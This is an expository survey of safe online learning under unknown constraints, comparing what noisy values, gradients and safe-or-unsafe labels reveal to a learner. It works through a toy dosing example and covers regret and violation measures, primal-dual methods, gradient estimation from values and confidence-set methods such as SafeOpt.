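# What a learner observes about an unknown safety constraint: noisy values, gradients and safe-or-unsafe labels in online learning

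## The learning problem and the signals a constraint can send

In safe online learning, a learner acts repeatedly and tries to keep its losses low while respecting a limit whose position it does not know. The subject grew out of online convex optimization, which Zinkevich formalized in 2003. In that framework, the losses can change arbitrarily from round to round, and the learner is measured against the best fixed action in hindsight. The learner is given the set of permitted actions at the start, but in many applications nobody can specify that set in advance. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Safety Constraints* (Chaudhary and Kalathil, 2021) gives the example of an electricity grid, where the controller managing demand must keep line flows and voltages within bounds, but which actions do so depends on line parameters that the controller typically does not know.

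A learner can't find the limit without some information about it. The feedback model specifies what the learner observes after each action, and most results in the field depend on it. A meter might return a noisy number, a simulator might return a number and a slope, and a human supervisor will more often say only "safe" or "unsafe".

### The protocol, and an example to carry along

The game lasts $T$ rounds. The learner knows the set $\mathcal{X}$ of possible actions, usually a convex region of $d$-dimensional space. An action $x$ is safe when $g(x) \le 0$, but the learner does not know the constraint function $g$. Each round $t$ has three steps.

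1. The learner picks an action $x_t$ from $\mathcal{X}$.
2. An adversary picks a loss function $f_t$, and the learner suffers the loss $f_t(x_t)$.
3. The learner receives some information about $f_t$ and a signal about $g$.

In this field, "adversary" means that no assumption is made about where the losses come from. In most work on unknown constraints, the learner sees all of the loss function $f_t$, or at least its gradient at the played action $x_t$, but has limited information about the constraint $g$. The phrase "bandit feedback" means a single number or label at the played action, and papers differ on whether it refers to the loss or the constraint. *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints* (Sridharan and Yoo, 2024) models the constraint signal as a random draw whose distribution depends only on the constraint value at the played action, which covers both noisy values and safe-or-unsafe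 labels.

An invented example with one unknown number makes the differences between signals easy to compute. The actions are the numbers from 0 to 1. The loss is $-x$ in every round, so larger actions are better. The constraint is $x - \theta \le 0$, where $\theta$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 and is unknown to the learner. The learner does know that the constraint has slope 1 and that action 0 is safe. The action could be a dose that does more good the larger it is, up to a threshold $\theta$ above which it harms. Numerical calculations use $\theta = 0.5$ and $T = 10{,}000$. The example is a toy, but *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) uses the same interval and loss to prove limits that hold for every algorithm.

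### Regret, safety and violation

Regret is the learner's total loss minus that of the best fixed action that satisfies the constraint:

$$R_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \bigl[\, f_t(x_t) - f_t(u) \,\bigr],$$

where $u$ is that best safe action. In the example $u$ is $\theta$ itself, so the regret is the sum of the shortfalls $\theta - x_t$. A learner that never leaves 0 has regret $\theta T$, or 5,000. What one hopes for is sublinear regret, meaning that $R_T / T$ tends to zero and the learner does as well per round, in the long run, as if it had known the answer. The usual yardstick is $\sqrt{T}$, because online gradient descent attains that order when the learner knows the constraint, and no algorithm can beat it in general.

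When the constraint changes over time, an action can satisfy it on average or in every round. A natural benchmark is the best action that satisfies the constraints on average. However, Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu proved in 2009 that no algorithm can keep both its regret against this benchmark and its total violation sublinear when the constraints are adversarial (recounted in Hutchinson, Chen and Alizadeh, *Optimistic Safety for Online Convex Optimization with Unknown Linear Constraints*, 2024). Later work therefore uses a weaker benchmark, a single action that satisfies the constraint in every round (described in *Optimal Anytime Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, 2025).

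A learner can have low regret and still be unsafe. In the example, a learner that plays 1 in every round has regret $-5{,}000$, far better than the benchmark, because it ignores the limit. Every guarantee in this field therefore has two parts, one for regret and one for safety.

The stricter safety requirement is per-round safety, under which every played action must satisfy the constraint. Chaudhary and Kalathil require that all of $x_1, \dots, x_T$ be safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\delta$ is a small number chosen beforehand. If the signals are exact, the learner can guarantee safety with certainty. Hutchinson and colleagues also study a milder version, which requires only that the expected constraint value be at most zero in each round. This version permits considerable violation of the constraint, as the noisy case of the example will show.

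The looser kind lets the learner violate the constraint and adds up the damage. Early work summed the raw values $g(x_t)$, and Yuan and Lamperski (2018), in *Online convex optimization for cumulative constraints*, pointed out the weakness of this: rounds spent well inside the safe set cancel rounds spent outside it. Hard violation removes the cancellation by counting only the positive parts,

$$V_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} [g(x_t)]_+, \qquad [a]_+ = \max\{a, 0\}.$$

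Aggarwal illustrates the gap between the plain sum and the hard violation with constraint values that alternate between $-1$ and $+1$. For even $T$, the plain sum is 0 and the hard violation is $T/2$. Aggarwal's preferred measure, budget violation, lies between the two and is 1 here. Some authors use the abbreviation CCV (cumulative constraint violation) for the hard violation, while others use it for the positive part of the plain sum.

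### Why the learner needs a baseline action

Per-round safety applies from the first round, when the learner has observed nothing. Chaudhary and Kalathil call it "clearly" impossible to meet without a further assumption. They assume that the learner starts with a baseline action it knows to be safe, and this assumption has become standard. In the example, the learner can identify such an action if it knows only that the constraint rises with $x$ and that some action is safe, because 0 must then be safe. If it did not know the sign of the slope, either end of the interval could be the unsafe one, and it would have to guess its first action.

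A known safe baseline is a fairly realistic assumption, because someone is usually already running the grid with conservative settings. Chaudhary and Kalathil argue that the records of that operation can also supply the constraint value at the baseline. In *Provable Safe Reinforcement Learning with Binary Feedback*, Bennett, Misra and Kallus (2022) similarly assume that a cleaning robot that must not fall down the stairs can always stay safe by standing still.

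A learner that knows one safe action may still be unable to learn the constraint. Sridharan and Yoo give an example in which the constraint is $\langle f, x \rangle \le 0$ for an unknown vector $f$ of length at most one, and the learner knows only that the origin is safe. The constraint value at the origin is zero for every $f$, so the learner observes only noise there, learns nothing about $f$, and has to keep playing the origin. The learner lacks slack, which is the amount by which the constraint value at the known safe action, the baseline, falls below the limit. With some slack, the learner can make small moves around the baseline that it knows are safe, and those moves reveal $f$.

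How much slack a learner needs at the baseline depends on the signal it receives. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with First-order Feedback*, by Hutchinson and Alizadeh, gives the learner an exact value and gradient and requires only $g(0) \le 0$, so the baseline may be on the limit. *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback*, by the same two authors, replaces the gradient with several values. Because the learner must now play nearby actions too, the paper requires $g(0) \le -\epsilon$ for some positive $\epsilon$ and a ball of safe actions around the baseline.

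### The signals

The table lists the main signals, with what each would show in the example if the learner played action 0 and $\theta$ were 0.5.

| Signal after playing $x_t$ | In the example, at action 0 |
|---|---|
| Full function: all of $g$ | the line $x - 0.5$ |
| Value with gradient: $g(x_t)$ and $\nabla g(x_t)$ | $-0.5$ and 1 |
| Several values: $g$ at each of several actions played in the round | $-0.5$, and a second value at a nearby action |
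| One noisy value: $g(x_t)$ plus random error | $-0.5$ plus error, perhaps $-0.43$ |
| Random label: "unsafe" with a probability that depends on $g(x_t)$ | "unsafe" with probability 0.38, under a logistic rule |
| Deterministic label: the sign of $g(x_t)$ | "safe" |
| Gradient alone: $\nabla g(x_t)$ | 1 |

**The full function.** If the learner sees all of $g$ after the first round and $g$ never changes, it has nothing left to learn about the constraint. The problem remains difficult when each round brings a new constraint $g_t$, which the learner sees only after acting. *Breaking the $O(\sqrt{T})$ Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier* (Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze, 2026) analyzes a simple method for this case. The learner keeps the set of actions that satisfy every constraint revealed so far, takes a step downhill on the latest loss, and moves to the nearest point in the set. In two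 dimensions, this gives regret of order $\sqrt{T}$ and hard violation of order $T^{1/3}$, although many had believed that $\sqrt{T}$ was the best possible order for both. The proof uses the fact that if the learner oversteps by a distance $p$, the newest constraint must have cut off part of the set, reducing either its area or its perimeter by an amount that depends on $p$. Since both are finite at the start, the number of large oversteps is limited.

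**Exact values, with or without gradients.** In the example a single exact value is enough: the learner plays 0, sees $-\theta$, and plays $\theta$ from then on, for a total regret of 0.5. With a curved constraint in many dimensions one value does not go so far, and the gradient starts to matter. For a convex $g$ the value and gradient at $x_t$ give a lower bound on $g$ everywhere,

$$g(y) \ge g(x_t) + \nabla g(x_t)^\top (y - x_t),$$

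so the learner can rule out every $y$ for which the right-hand side is positive, without going near it. To rule an action *in* it also needs an upper bound, and hence some assumption on how sharply $g$ can bend. This signal, first-order feedback, remains in steady use; *Data-Dependent Regret and Polyak Corrections for Constrained Online Convex Optimization* (2026) takes it as its setting, with a fixed constraint.

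**Several values.** A learner without gradients can estimate them from differences between observed values. In *Safe Online Convex Optimization with Multi-Point Feedback* (Hutchinson and Alizadeh, 2024), the learner plays $x_t$ and $d$ further points, each a small distance $\delta$ from $x_t$ along a different coordinate axis. The gradient estimate has error at most $\tfrac{1}{2}\sqrt{d}\,L\delta$, where $L$ bounds the curvature, so shrinking $\delta$ makes the error arbitrarily small. All $d+1$ points count as actions, so each must be safe.

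That calculation assumes exact values. With noise, it matters whether the errors at neighboring points are the same. *Log Barriers for Safe Black-box Optimization with Application to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) distinguishes two-point feedback, in which two readings share the same disturbance, from one-point feedback, in which each reading may have its own. A shared disturbance cancels when one reading is subtracted from the other, so the learner gets a noise-free slope, but the constraint's level remains noisy. In the example, two readings with the same error would give the slope of 1, which the learner already knew, and leave $\theta$ as uncertain as before.

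**One noisy value.** Now suppose each reading has an independent Gaussian error with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. If the learner subtracts its reading from the action it played, it gets $\theta$ plus an error with the same standard deviation, whatever the action. After $n$ plays, the average of these estimates, $\hat\theta_n$, has a typical error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$.

A cautious learner cannot simply play $\hat\theta_n$, which is too high about half the time. It has to subtract a margin. A standard bound, which *An information-theoretic lower bound in time-uniform estimation* (2024) uses as its worked case, puts the chance of an error larger than $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2/\alpha)/n}$ at no more than $\alpha$. Choosing $\alpha = 2/T^2$ makes the margin $2\sigma\sqrt{\log T/n}$, and the chance that it fails in any of the $T$ rounds is then at most $2/T$. On average the learner falls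 short of $\theta$ by the margin, so its regret is roughly

$$\sum_{n=1}^{T} 2\sigma\sqrt{\frac{\log T}{n}} \;\approx\; 4\sigma\sqrt{T \log T}.$$

For $\sigma = 0.1$ and $T = 10{,}000$, $\sigma\sqrt{T\log T}$ is about 30. Multiplying by the factor of 4 gives a regret of about 121, or 0.012 per round. The margin is 0.06 after a hundred plays and 0.006 after ten thousand.

The logarithm in this calculation comes partly from adding up failure probabilities round by round. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), which addresses the same statistical problem in a different field, notes that this simple sum gives a margin of order $\sqrt{\log t / t}$, while the best possible margin is of order $\sqrt{\log\log t/t}$. At $t = 10{,}000$, $\log t$ is 9.2 and $\log\log t$ is 2.2, so the margin shrinks by a factor of about two. This improvement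 requires a fixed failure probability, such as 5 percent, because one that shrinks like $2/T$ reintroduces a $\log T$.

If the learner drops the margin and plays $\hat\theta_n$ itself, its expected regret falls from 121 to about 0.5. Its expected constraint value is zero in every round after the first, which satisfies the in-expectation version of safety. But in any given round it has an even chance of exceeding the limit, and its expected hard violation is about $\sigma\sqrt{2T/\pi}$, or 8. Whether avoiding 8 units of violation is worth 120 units of regret depends on what is being dosed.

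A deterministic label is exact, but in the example it is useless to a learner that must be safe in every round. At action 0 the label is "safe" for every possible $\theta$. The learner can never certify a positive action, because some possible $\theta$ lies below it, so it stays at 0 and has regret $\theta T = 5{,}000$. Allowing a failure probability $\delta$ hardly helps, because a learner that meets this weaker guarantee for every $\theta$ can leave 0 with probability at most $\delta$. Sridharan and Yoo prove the general version for constraint values. Suppose that knowing $g$ everywhere on a set of safe actions does not certify any action outside the set, and that every action in the set is worse than the best safe action by at least $c$ per round. Then any learner that guarantees safety has regret at least $cT$.

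Random labels can reveal $\theta$ even if the learner stays at action 0. If the chance of an "unsafe" label there depends on how large $\theta$ is, in a way the learner knows, the learner can work out $\theta$ by counting the labels. Another option is to let the learner ask about actions it does not take. Bennett and colleagues use an expert who labels state-action pairs between episodes. By asking such an expert a few questions, the learner could locate $\theta$ without anyone taking an unsafe action.

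### Why the signals form only a partial order

The table only partly ranks the signals from most to least informative. A learner with the full function can compute every other signal, and a learner with an exact value can reproduce either kind of label or a noisy value by taking the value's sign or adding noise to it. In other pairs, neither signal can be used to reproduce the other.

A learner facing an unknown constraint cannot rely on the constraint's gradients alone. Aggarwal explains that adding a constant to the constraint changes which actions are safe but leaves the gradient unchanged. Ordinary online learning can run on loss gradients alone because a constant added to the loss cancels in the regret. In the example, the gradient is 1 in every round for every $\theta$, so the cautious learner stays at 0, as it does with the deterministic label.

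The comparison reverses if the learner starts with different knowledge. Suppose the constraint is $ax - b \le 0$, with $b$ known and the positive slope $a$ unknown. The value at action 0 is $-b$, which the learner already knows, but the gradient there is $a$, which is enough to compute the limit $b/a$. In Sridharan and Yoo's example, one exact gradient would also let the learner leave the origin, where it is otherwise stuck.

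Noisy values and deterministic labels are also hard to rank. A single noisy value near the limit may leave the learner unsure whether it just broke the constraint, while a deterministic label removes that doubt. But Bennett and colleagues illustrate a case in which labels are less informative, even though they contain no error. The learner knows that the safety function is linear and has observed one cluster of safe points and one of unsafe points. Labels alone leave the whole region between the clusters uncertain, but with noisy values the learner can fit a line and estimate where it crosses zero, leaving only a narrow strip uncertain.

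### Three questions that change the answer

The guarantees a learner can give depend on the signal and on three other features of the problem. Papers combine these three in different ways.

The noisy learner in the example could average its readings because the constraint was fixed, so they all concerned the same $\theta$. If $\theta$ moves, even an exact value shows only where it was in the round just played. Authors commonly distinguish stochastic constraints, drawn afresh each round from one distribution, from adversarial constraints, which follow no pattern; *Constrained Online Convex Optimization without Slater's Condition* (2026) states separate guarantees for the two. Against a fixed $\theta$, the learner without a margin kept both its regret and its hard violation small. But Aggarwal proves that no algorithm can keep both sublinear when it observes noisy values of a changing constraint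 and the noise has no fixed distribution.

*Is the signal noisy?* In the example, noise raises a safe learner's regret from 0.5 to about 121. Noise can also make the learner overcount its violations. When the learner is exactly on the limit, its true violation is zero, but the positive part of a Gaussian reading averages $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, as Aggarwal notes. For $\sigma = 0.1$ this is about 0.04 per round, so over 10,000 rounds the learner would record about 400 units of violation that never happened.

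The deterministic label, useless when every round must be safe, becomes excellent when the learner may sometimes violate the constraint. The learner plays 1/2, moves up or down according to the label, and keeps halving the interval that contains $\theta$. Its distance from $\theta$ in round $t$ is at most $2^{-t}$, so its regret and its hard violation are each at most 1 over the whole game, compared with a regret of 5,000 for the learner that must always be safe. With richer signals, requiring safety in every round can add much less regret. Earlier methods observe the constraint's value and subgradient (a gradient that also makes sense at corners) and keep the plain sum of constraint values at or below zero, with regret of order $\sqrt{T}$. Hutchinson and Alizadeh's *Constrained Online Convex Optimization with Polyak Feasibility Steps* uses the same observations to achieve safety in every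 round, with regret still of order $\sqrt{T}$.

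## Values and subgradients when violations could average out, 2012 to 2019

Researchers in this field first used the plain sum of constraint values to save computing time. When the learner knows the safe set, online gradient descent takes a step down the slope of the latest loss and then moves to the nearest safe action. This second move, called projection, is easy to compute if the set is a ball or a box, but for a complicated set the learner has to solve an optimization problem in every round. *Trading Regret for Efficiency* (Mahdavi, Jin and Yang, 2011; journal version 2012) gives the example of the cone of positive semidefinite matrices, where each projection requires a full eigendecomposition.

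They proposed a learner that projects onto a simple ball containing the safe set, rather than onto the safe set itself. The learner may leave the safe set in some rounds and has to satisfy the constraint only in the long run, meaning that $\sum_t g(x_t)$ must grow more slowly than $T$. In their main setting, the learner knows the constraint functions from the start. First-order feedback came in more or less as a by-product, because the algorithm evaluates $g$ and its gradient only at the played action, so it runs unchanged for a learner that does not know $g$ and receives both after acting.

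### A penalty weight that responds to violations

The obvious substitute for projecting is to add a penalty for violations and run gradient descent on $f_t(x) + w\,[g(x)]_+$ with a fixed weight $w$. In the dose example from the previous section (loss $-x$, limit $\theta = 0.5$), a weight of 2 works, because above the limit the penalty pushes the action down harder than the loss pushes it up, so the action never gets more than one step past the limit. If the loss were $-3x$, the same penalty would be too weak, and the action would climb to 1 and stay there. Mahdavi and colleagues prove that for any fixed weight, some losses and some constraint make either the regret or the total violation grow in proportion to $T$.

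So the weight has to depend on what the learner observes. Write $\lambda_t$ for the weight in round $t$, $\eta$ for the step size and $\mathcal{B}$ for the ball. Mahdavi and colleagues work with the function

$$\mathcal{L}_t(x, \lambda) = f_t(x) + \lambda\, g(x) - \frac{c\,\eta}{2}\lambda^2,$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. The learner moves $x$ to make this function smaller and $\lambda$ to make it larger. Optimizers call $x$ the primal variable and $\lambda$ the dual variable, hence the name "primal-dual" for the method. With a single constraint, and starting from $\lambda_1 = 0$, one step is

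$$x_{t+1} = \Pi_{\mathcal{B}}\bigl[x_t - \eta\,(\nabla f_t(x_t) + \lambda_t \nabla g(x_t))\bigr],$$

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \bigl[(1 - c\,\eta^2)\lambda_t + \eta\, g(x_t)\bigr]_+ ,$$

where $\Pi_{\mathcal{B}}$ is the cheap projection onto the ball.

The constraint's gradient appears only in the first line, where it sets the direction of the push, and its value appears only in the second, where it updates the weight that controls how strong the push is. One violation raises the weight by just $\eta\, g(x_t)$, so a strong push takes a long run of violations to build up, and a run of safe rounds weakens it again. The learner needs the value to tell whether it should retreat and the gradient to tell in which direction.

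In the example the constraint's gradient is always 1, so the action rises while the weight $\lambda_t$ is below 1 and falls while it is above. With $\eta = 0.01$ and a starting action of 0, the action climbs by 0.01 a round for the first 50 rounds, and the weight stays at zero because the observed values are negative. The weight starts to grow only after the action passes 0.5, so the learner finds the limit by crossing it.

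The term with $c$ shrinks the weight slightly each round. Without it, a large weight could produce very large steps, and the proof needs it to cancel terms in $\lambda_t^2$. However, with $c = 4$, which suits slopes of 1, a weight of 1 loses 0.0004 per round, and only an observed constraint value of 0.04 offsets that loss. The method therefore settles at 0.54 instead of 0.5, and over 10,000 rounds the excess of 0.04 adds up to 400.

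With $\eta$ of order $1/\sqrt{T}$, the analysis ends in an inequality of the form

$$R_T + \frac{\bigl[\sum_t g(x_t)\bigr]_+^2}{C_1\sqrt{T}} \le C_2\sqrt{T},$$

where $C_1$ and $C_2$ do not depend on $T$. The squared term cannot be negative, so the regret is at most of order $\sqrt{T}$. The violation comes out worse because regret *can* be negative. A learner outside the safe set may beat the best safe action by some amount $F$ in every round, so the inequality has to cover the case $R_T = -FT$. That leaves the squared sum bounded only by something of order $\sqrt{T} \cdot T$, and the sum itself by $T^{3/4}$. At $T = 10{,}000$, constants aside, this is 1,000 against 100 for the regret.

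Mahdavi and colleagues also show how to eliminate the summed violation. The learner aims for a tighter constraint, $g(x) \le -\gamma$, with $\gamma$ of order $T^{-1/4}$. Over $T$ rounds the extra margin adds up to order $T^{3/4}$, enough to bring the sum to zero or below, but the regret also rises to order $T^{3/4}$. The constraint's gradient must stay away from zero near the boundary, because otherwise even a slight tightening could shrink the safe set a great deal.

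### From $T^{3/4}$ to $\sqrt{T}$ with the same signal

Jenatton, Huang and Archambeau (2015), in *Adaptive Algorithms for Online Convex Optimization with Long-term Constraints*, kept the primal-dual step but let the step sizes and the leak shrink from round to round, so the learner no longer needs to know $T$ beforehand. A parameter $\beta$ between 0 and 1 sets the trade-off: the regret is of order $T^{\max\{\beta,\,1-\beta\}}$ and the summed violation of order $T^{1-\beta/2}$. Choosing $\beta = 1/2$ recovers the 2012 rates, and $\beta = 2/3$ gives $T^{2/3}$ for both. Mahdavi and colleagues had reached $T^{2/3}$ for both with a different method, but only for linear constraints. (Exact values and gradients at one action reveal a set of linear constraints completely, so in that case only the computing problem is left.)

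Their experiments show that a method with a better exponent in its regret bound can still have higher regret in practice. This happened to the 2012 method on two classification data sets. Its theory prescribed steps two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the new method's, and its actions never got near the limit before the data ran out.

In 2018 Yuan and Lamperski obtained the same pair of exponents for hard violation. They also bounded the sum of squared violations by order $T^{1-\beta}$, as Hutchinson and Alizadeh recount. The share of rounds with a violation above any fixed size therefore tends to zero as $T$ grows, though the bound still allows large violations in individual early rounds.

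A year earlier, *Online Convex Optimization with Stochastic Constraints* (Yu, Neely and Wei, 2017) had closed the gap between regret and summed violation by proving bounds of order $\sqrt{T}$ for both. In its setting, a new constraint $g_t$ is drawn each round from one unknown distribution. The bounds hold in expectation and, up to a logarithmic factor, with high probability. A fixed constraint is the special case without randomness, where the bounds hold with certainty. The learner formally receives the whole function after acting, but the update uses only its value and subgradient at $x_t$.

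Their weight, which they call a virtual queue, does not leak. It also grows by a forecast of the constraint value at the *next* action, where the 2012 method used the value at the last one:

$$Q_{t+1} = \bigl[\,Q_t + g_t(x_t) + \nabla g_t(x_t)^\top (x_{t+1} - x_t)\,\bigr]_+ .$$

The gradient thus does two jobs, giving the direction of the push and correcting the value that sets its force.

Slater's condition replaces the leak. It assumes that some action has an expected constraint value of at most $-\epsilon$, though the learner need not know which one. Once the queue passes a threshold of order $\sqrt{T}$, the constraint term dominates the step and the queue shrinks on average by at least $\epsilon/2$ per round, so it stays at order $\sqrt{T}$. The summed violation exceeds the final queue by at most the total distance between successive actions times a bound on the constraint's slope, and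 this product is also of order $\sqrt{T}$. The 2012 analysis lost a factor of $T^{1/4}$ because it had to allow for a regret of $-FT$, which is unnecessary here.

*A Low Complexity Algorithm with $O(\sqrt{T})$ Regret and $O(1)$ Constraint Violations* (2016), by Yu and Neely, gives an earlier and seemingly stronger guarantee, keeping the summed violation of a fixed constraint below a constant. Hutchinson and Alizadeh treat this line of work separately because its methods solve an optimization problem involving the constraint function in every round, which a learner that sees $g$ only at the played action cannot do.

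### Making a gradient out of values

Many instruments report a value but not a slope. Mahdavi and colleagues also treat this case, in which the learner still sees the losses in full but observes only the constraint's values. It can still update the weight, which requires only those values, but it has to estimate the direction of the push.

Flaxman, Kalai and McMahan had shown in 2005, for losses, that a single value per round can serve. The learner draws a random direction $u$ of length one, plays $x + \zeta u$ for a small distance $\zeta$, and forms

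$$\frac{d}{\zeta}\, g(x + \zeta u)\, u .$$

On average this one-point estimate equals the gradient of a smoothed version of $g$, in which each value is the mean of $g$ over a ball of radius $\zeta$. Individual estimates can be far from this average. In the example, at action 0.3 with $\zeta = 0.01$, the learner gets $-19$ if it steps up and $+21$ if it steps down, which average to the true slope of 1. A smaller $\zeta$ makes the estimates vary more.

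The two-point estimate queries both sides:

$$\frac{d}{2\zeta}\bigl(g(x + \zeta u) - g(x - \zeta u)\bigr)\, u .$$

Here the level of $g$ cancels. In the example, the estimate is exactly 1 whichever direction the learner draws. In general, its length is at most $d$ times the steepest slope of $g$, however small $\zeta$ is.

This difference determines the regret rates. With one point, smoothing adds about $\zeta$ to the regret per round, or $\zeta T$ in all, while estimates of size $1/\zeta$ raise the usual $\sqrt{T}$ term to $\sqrt{T}/\zeta$. The best choice is $\zeta = T^{-1/4}$, which gives the regret of order $T^{3/4}$ that Flaxman and colleagues proved. With two points, the learner can make $\zeta$ tiny, and Agarwal, Dekel and Xiao recovered $\sqrt{T}$ in 2010.

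Mahdavi and colleagues applied the two-point estimate to constraints. Each round, their learner submits $x_t$ and queries $g$ at $x_t + \zeta u_t$ and $x_t - \zeta u_t$, with $\zeta$ of order $1/T$. It estimates the gradient from the difference of the two values and uses their average to update the constraint's weight. The regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$ and the expected summed violation is of order $T^{3/4}$, the same exponents as with true gradients. The constants depend on the dimension $d$.

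All this depends on exact values. If each reading had an independent error with standard deviation 0.1 and $\zeta$ were $1/10{,}000$, the estimated slope in the example would typically be off by about 700, when the true slope is 1.

Chen and Giannakis (2017), in *Bandit Convex Optimization for Scalable and Dynamic IoT Management*, study the reverse case, where the learner sees only values of the loss but sees the constraint itself after each decision. Cao and Liu (2019), in *Online Convex Optimization With Time-Varying Constraints and Bandit Feedback*, apply two-point feedback to constraints that change over time. They compare the learner with a benchmark that may also change from round to round. Their method keeps both regret and summed violation sublinear when the environment changes slowly enough, but tuning it requires knowing in advance roughly how much the environment will change.

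Methods that observe only one value per round came later. *Distributed Bandit Online Convex Optimization with Time-Varying Coupled Inequality Constraints* (2019) studies a network of learners that share a constraint, and presents what it describes as the first one-point algorithm for changing constraints. Without constraints, the algorithm's regret is of order $T^{3/4}$, the same as in the 2005 result. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) still use one-point sampling in networks of this kind, with constraints that the learners may violate along the way. For two-point feedback and constraints drawn independently from one distribution, a 2023 result cited by Hutchinson and colleagues improved the rates to $d\sqrt{T}$ for both regret and summed violation. Sharper rates for adversarial constraints came in 2024 and later.

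### What the sum allowed

None of these guarantees keeps a learner safe in a given round, as the example shows. When the method of Yu and colleagues starts at action 0 with the parameters they prescribe for $T = 10{,}000$, the action rises by 0.005 a round, passes the limit after 100 rounds and reaches 1, the most harmful dose available, after about 210. It stays there for about 140 rounds while the queue fills, then falls to 0 and climbs again. A full cycle takes about 890 rounds, and the cycles continue until the game ends.

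The summed violation never exceeds about 145. Regret in this example is minus that sum, and it never exceeds about 25. The learner does well by both measures, but it spends half of the 10,000 rounds above the limit, and its hard violation is about 1,600. The learner in the previous section that played its average noisy reading had a hard violation of 8. A longer game does not help, because the cycles get longer but keep the same amplitude, and the hard violation stays near 0.16 per round.

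Tightening the constraint, as in the 2012 paper, slightly lowers the level around which its values oscillate, but they still swing about as widely. The values can therefore sum to zero or less even if thousands of rounds are unsafe. Limiting only the sum is sensible for an advertising budget, one of the applications Jenatton and colleagues had in mind, because money left over on Monday can be spent on Tuesday. With drug doses, a low dose on Tuesday does not make up for an overdose on Monday, so each round has to be safe.

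These methods also start without a baseline action; Yu and colleagues let the learner choose its first action arbitrarily. The same feedback is enough to keep every round safe if the learner starts from an action strictly inside the limit, as Hutchinson and Alizadeh show with their Polyak feasibility steps.

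## Noisy values and separate exploration, 2015 to 2022

The methods in the previous section found the limit by crossing it. A learner that must be safe in every round has to know that an action is safe before playing it, and with noisy readings it can know this only with high probability. Between 2015 and 2022, several groups obtained high-probability safety guarantees using similar methods. The learner starts from a baseline action, works out which constraints are consistent with its readings, and plays only actions that satisfy all of those constraints. The groups differed on where the readings come from and how much effort the learner should devote to collecting them.

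### Fitting a linear constraint

Suppose the constraint is $Ax \le b$, where the learner knows the vector $b$ but not the matrix $A$. After playing $x_t$, it sees $y_t = Ax_t + w_t$, where $w_t$ is noise with mean zero. The learner can fit each row of $A$ separately, so we can consider one row $a$ and its readings $y_s = a^\top x_s + w_s$.

Regularised least squares chooses the vector that best predicts the readings, with a small penalty $\lambda$ on its squared length. The answer after $t$ rounds is

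$$\hat a_t = V_t^{-1} \sum_{s=1}^{t} y_s x_s, \qquad V_t = \lambda I + \sum_{s=1}^{t} x_s x_s^\top .$$

The data matrix $V_t$ records where the learner has played. It is large in directions the learner has tried often and stays near $\lambda$ in directions it has never tried. Substituting the formula for $y_s$ gives the error of the fit,

$$\hat a_t - a = V_t^{-1}\Bigl(\sum_{s=1}^{t} w_s x_s - \lambda a\Bigr),$$

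and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality turns this into a bound on the error in the predicted constraint value at any action $x$:

$$\bigl|(\hat a_t - a)^\top x\bigr| \le \beta_t \,\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}, \qquad \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} = \sqrt{x^\top V_t^{-1} x}.$$

The factor $\beta_t$ bounds the length of the bracket above, measured in the same norm. Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári proved in 2011 that one can take

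$$\beta_t = R\sqrt{d \log\frac{1 + tL^2/\lambda}{\delta}} + \sqrt{\lambda}\,L_A ,$$

where $R$ is the scale of the noise, $L$ bounds the length of the actions and $L_A$ bounds the length of $a$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ the bound then holds in all rounds at once. It also holds when the learner picks each action in the light of earlier readings, which textbook regression theory does not allow for and which a safe learner does all the time. With $m$ constraints, the learner uses $\delta/m$ for each row.

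These vectors form an ellipsoid around $\hat a_t$, the confidence set. An action is certainly safe, given the data, if it satisfies the constraint for every vector in the ellipsoid. That sounds like infinitely many conditions, but the largest value of $a^\top x$ over the ellipsoid is just the prediction plus the error bound, so the pessimistic set is

$$\bigl\{x : \hat a_t^\top x + \beta_t \|x\|_{V_t^{-1}} \le b\bigr\}.$$

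The margin is necessary. In a simulation with a square safe set, Chaudhary and Kalathil plotted the set that the fit would permit without the error bound, and parts of it extended beyond the true limit.

### Why small actions reveal little

Since $\beta_t$ grows only like $\sqrt{\log t}$, nearly all the learner's progress comes from shrinking the norm $\|x\|_{V_t^{-1}}$, which depends on the actions it chooses. This dependence wasn't visible in the dose example, where the constraint was $x - \theta \le 0$ and every action was equally good for estimating $\theta$.

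Now let the constraint be $ax \le b$, with $b = 0.5$ known and the slope $a$ unknown. The true slope is 1, so the limit is still at 0.5. A reading at action $x$ is $ax$ plus noise, and dividing it by $x$ gives an estimate of $a$ with typical error $\sigma/x$. At $x = 0$ the reading is pure noise. With $\sigma = 0.1$, a single reading at $x = 0.01$ has a typical error of 10, too large to be useful when the slope is 1. Reducing the error to 0.1 takes 10,000 readings at $x = 0.01$, but only 4 at $x = 0.5$.

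So the best actions to learn from are near the limit, where the learner cannot yet go. To start, it needs a prior bound on the slope $a$. If it knows that $a$ is at most 5, it can safely take any action up to $0.5/5 = 0.1$ before it has any readings. After $n$ readings at 0.1, its estimate of $a$ has a typical error of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If it adds a margin of four such errors, which is too small about once in 30,000 times, it can certify actions up to roughly 0.36 after 100 readings and 0.48 after 10,000.

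In several dimensions, the same thing happens separately in each direction. A learner that has moved along only one axis knows the constraint well along that axis and hardly at all along the others.

### SafeOpt and Gaussian processes

Researchers studied the general nonlinear problem this way several years before the linear one. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced SafeOpt, an algorithm that searches a finite set of actions for the one with the highest reward $f(x)$ while playing only safe actions, those with $f(x) \ge h$. Each round, the learner observes a single noisy number that serves as both the reward and the safety reading. The paper applied SafeOpt to film recommendation and to electrical stimulation of the spinal cord in injured patients, where some settings cause pain.

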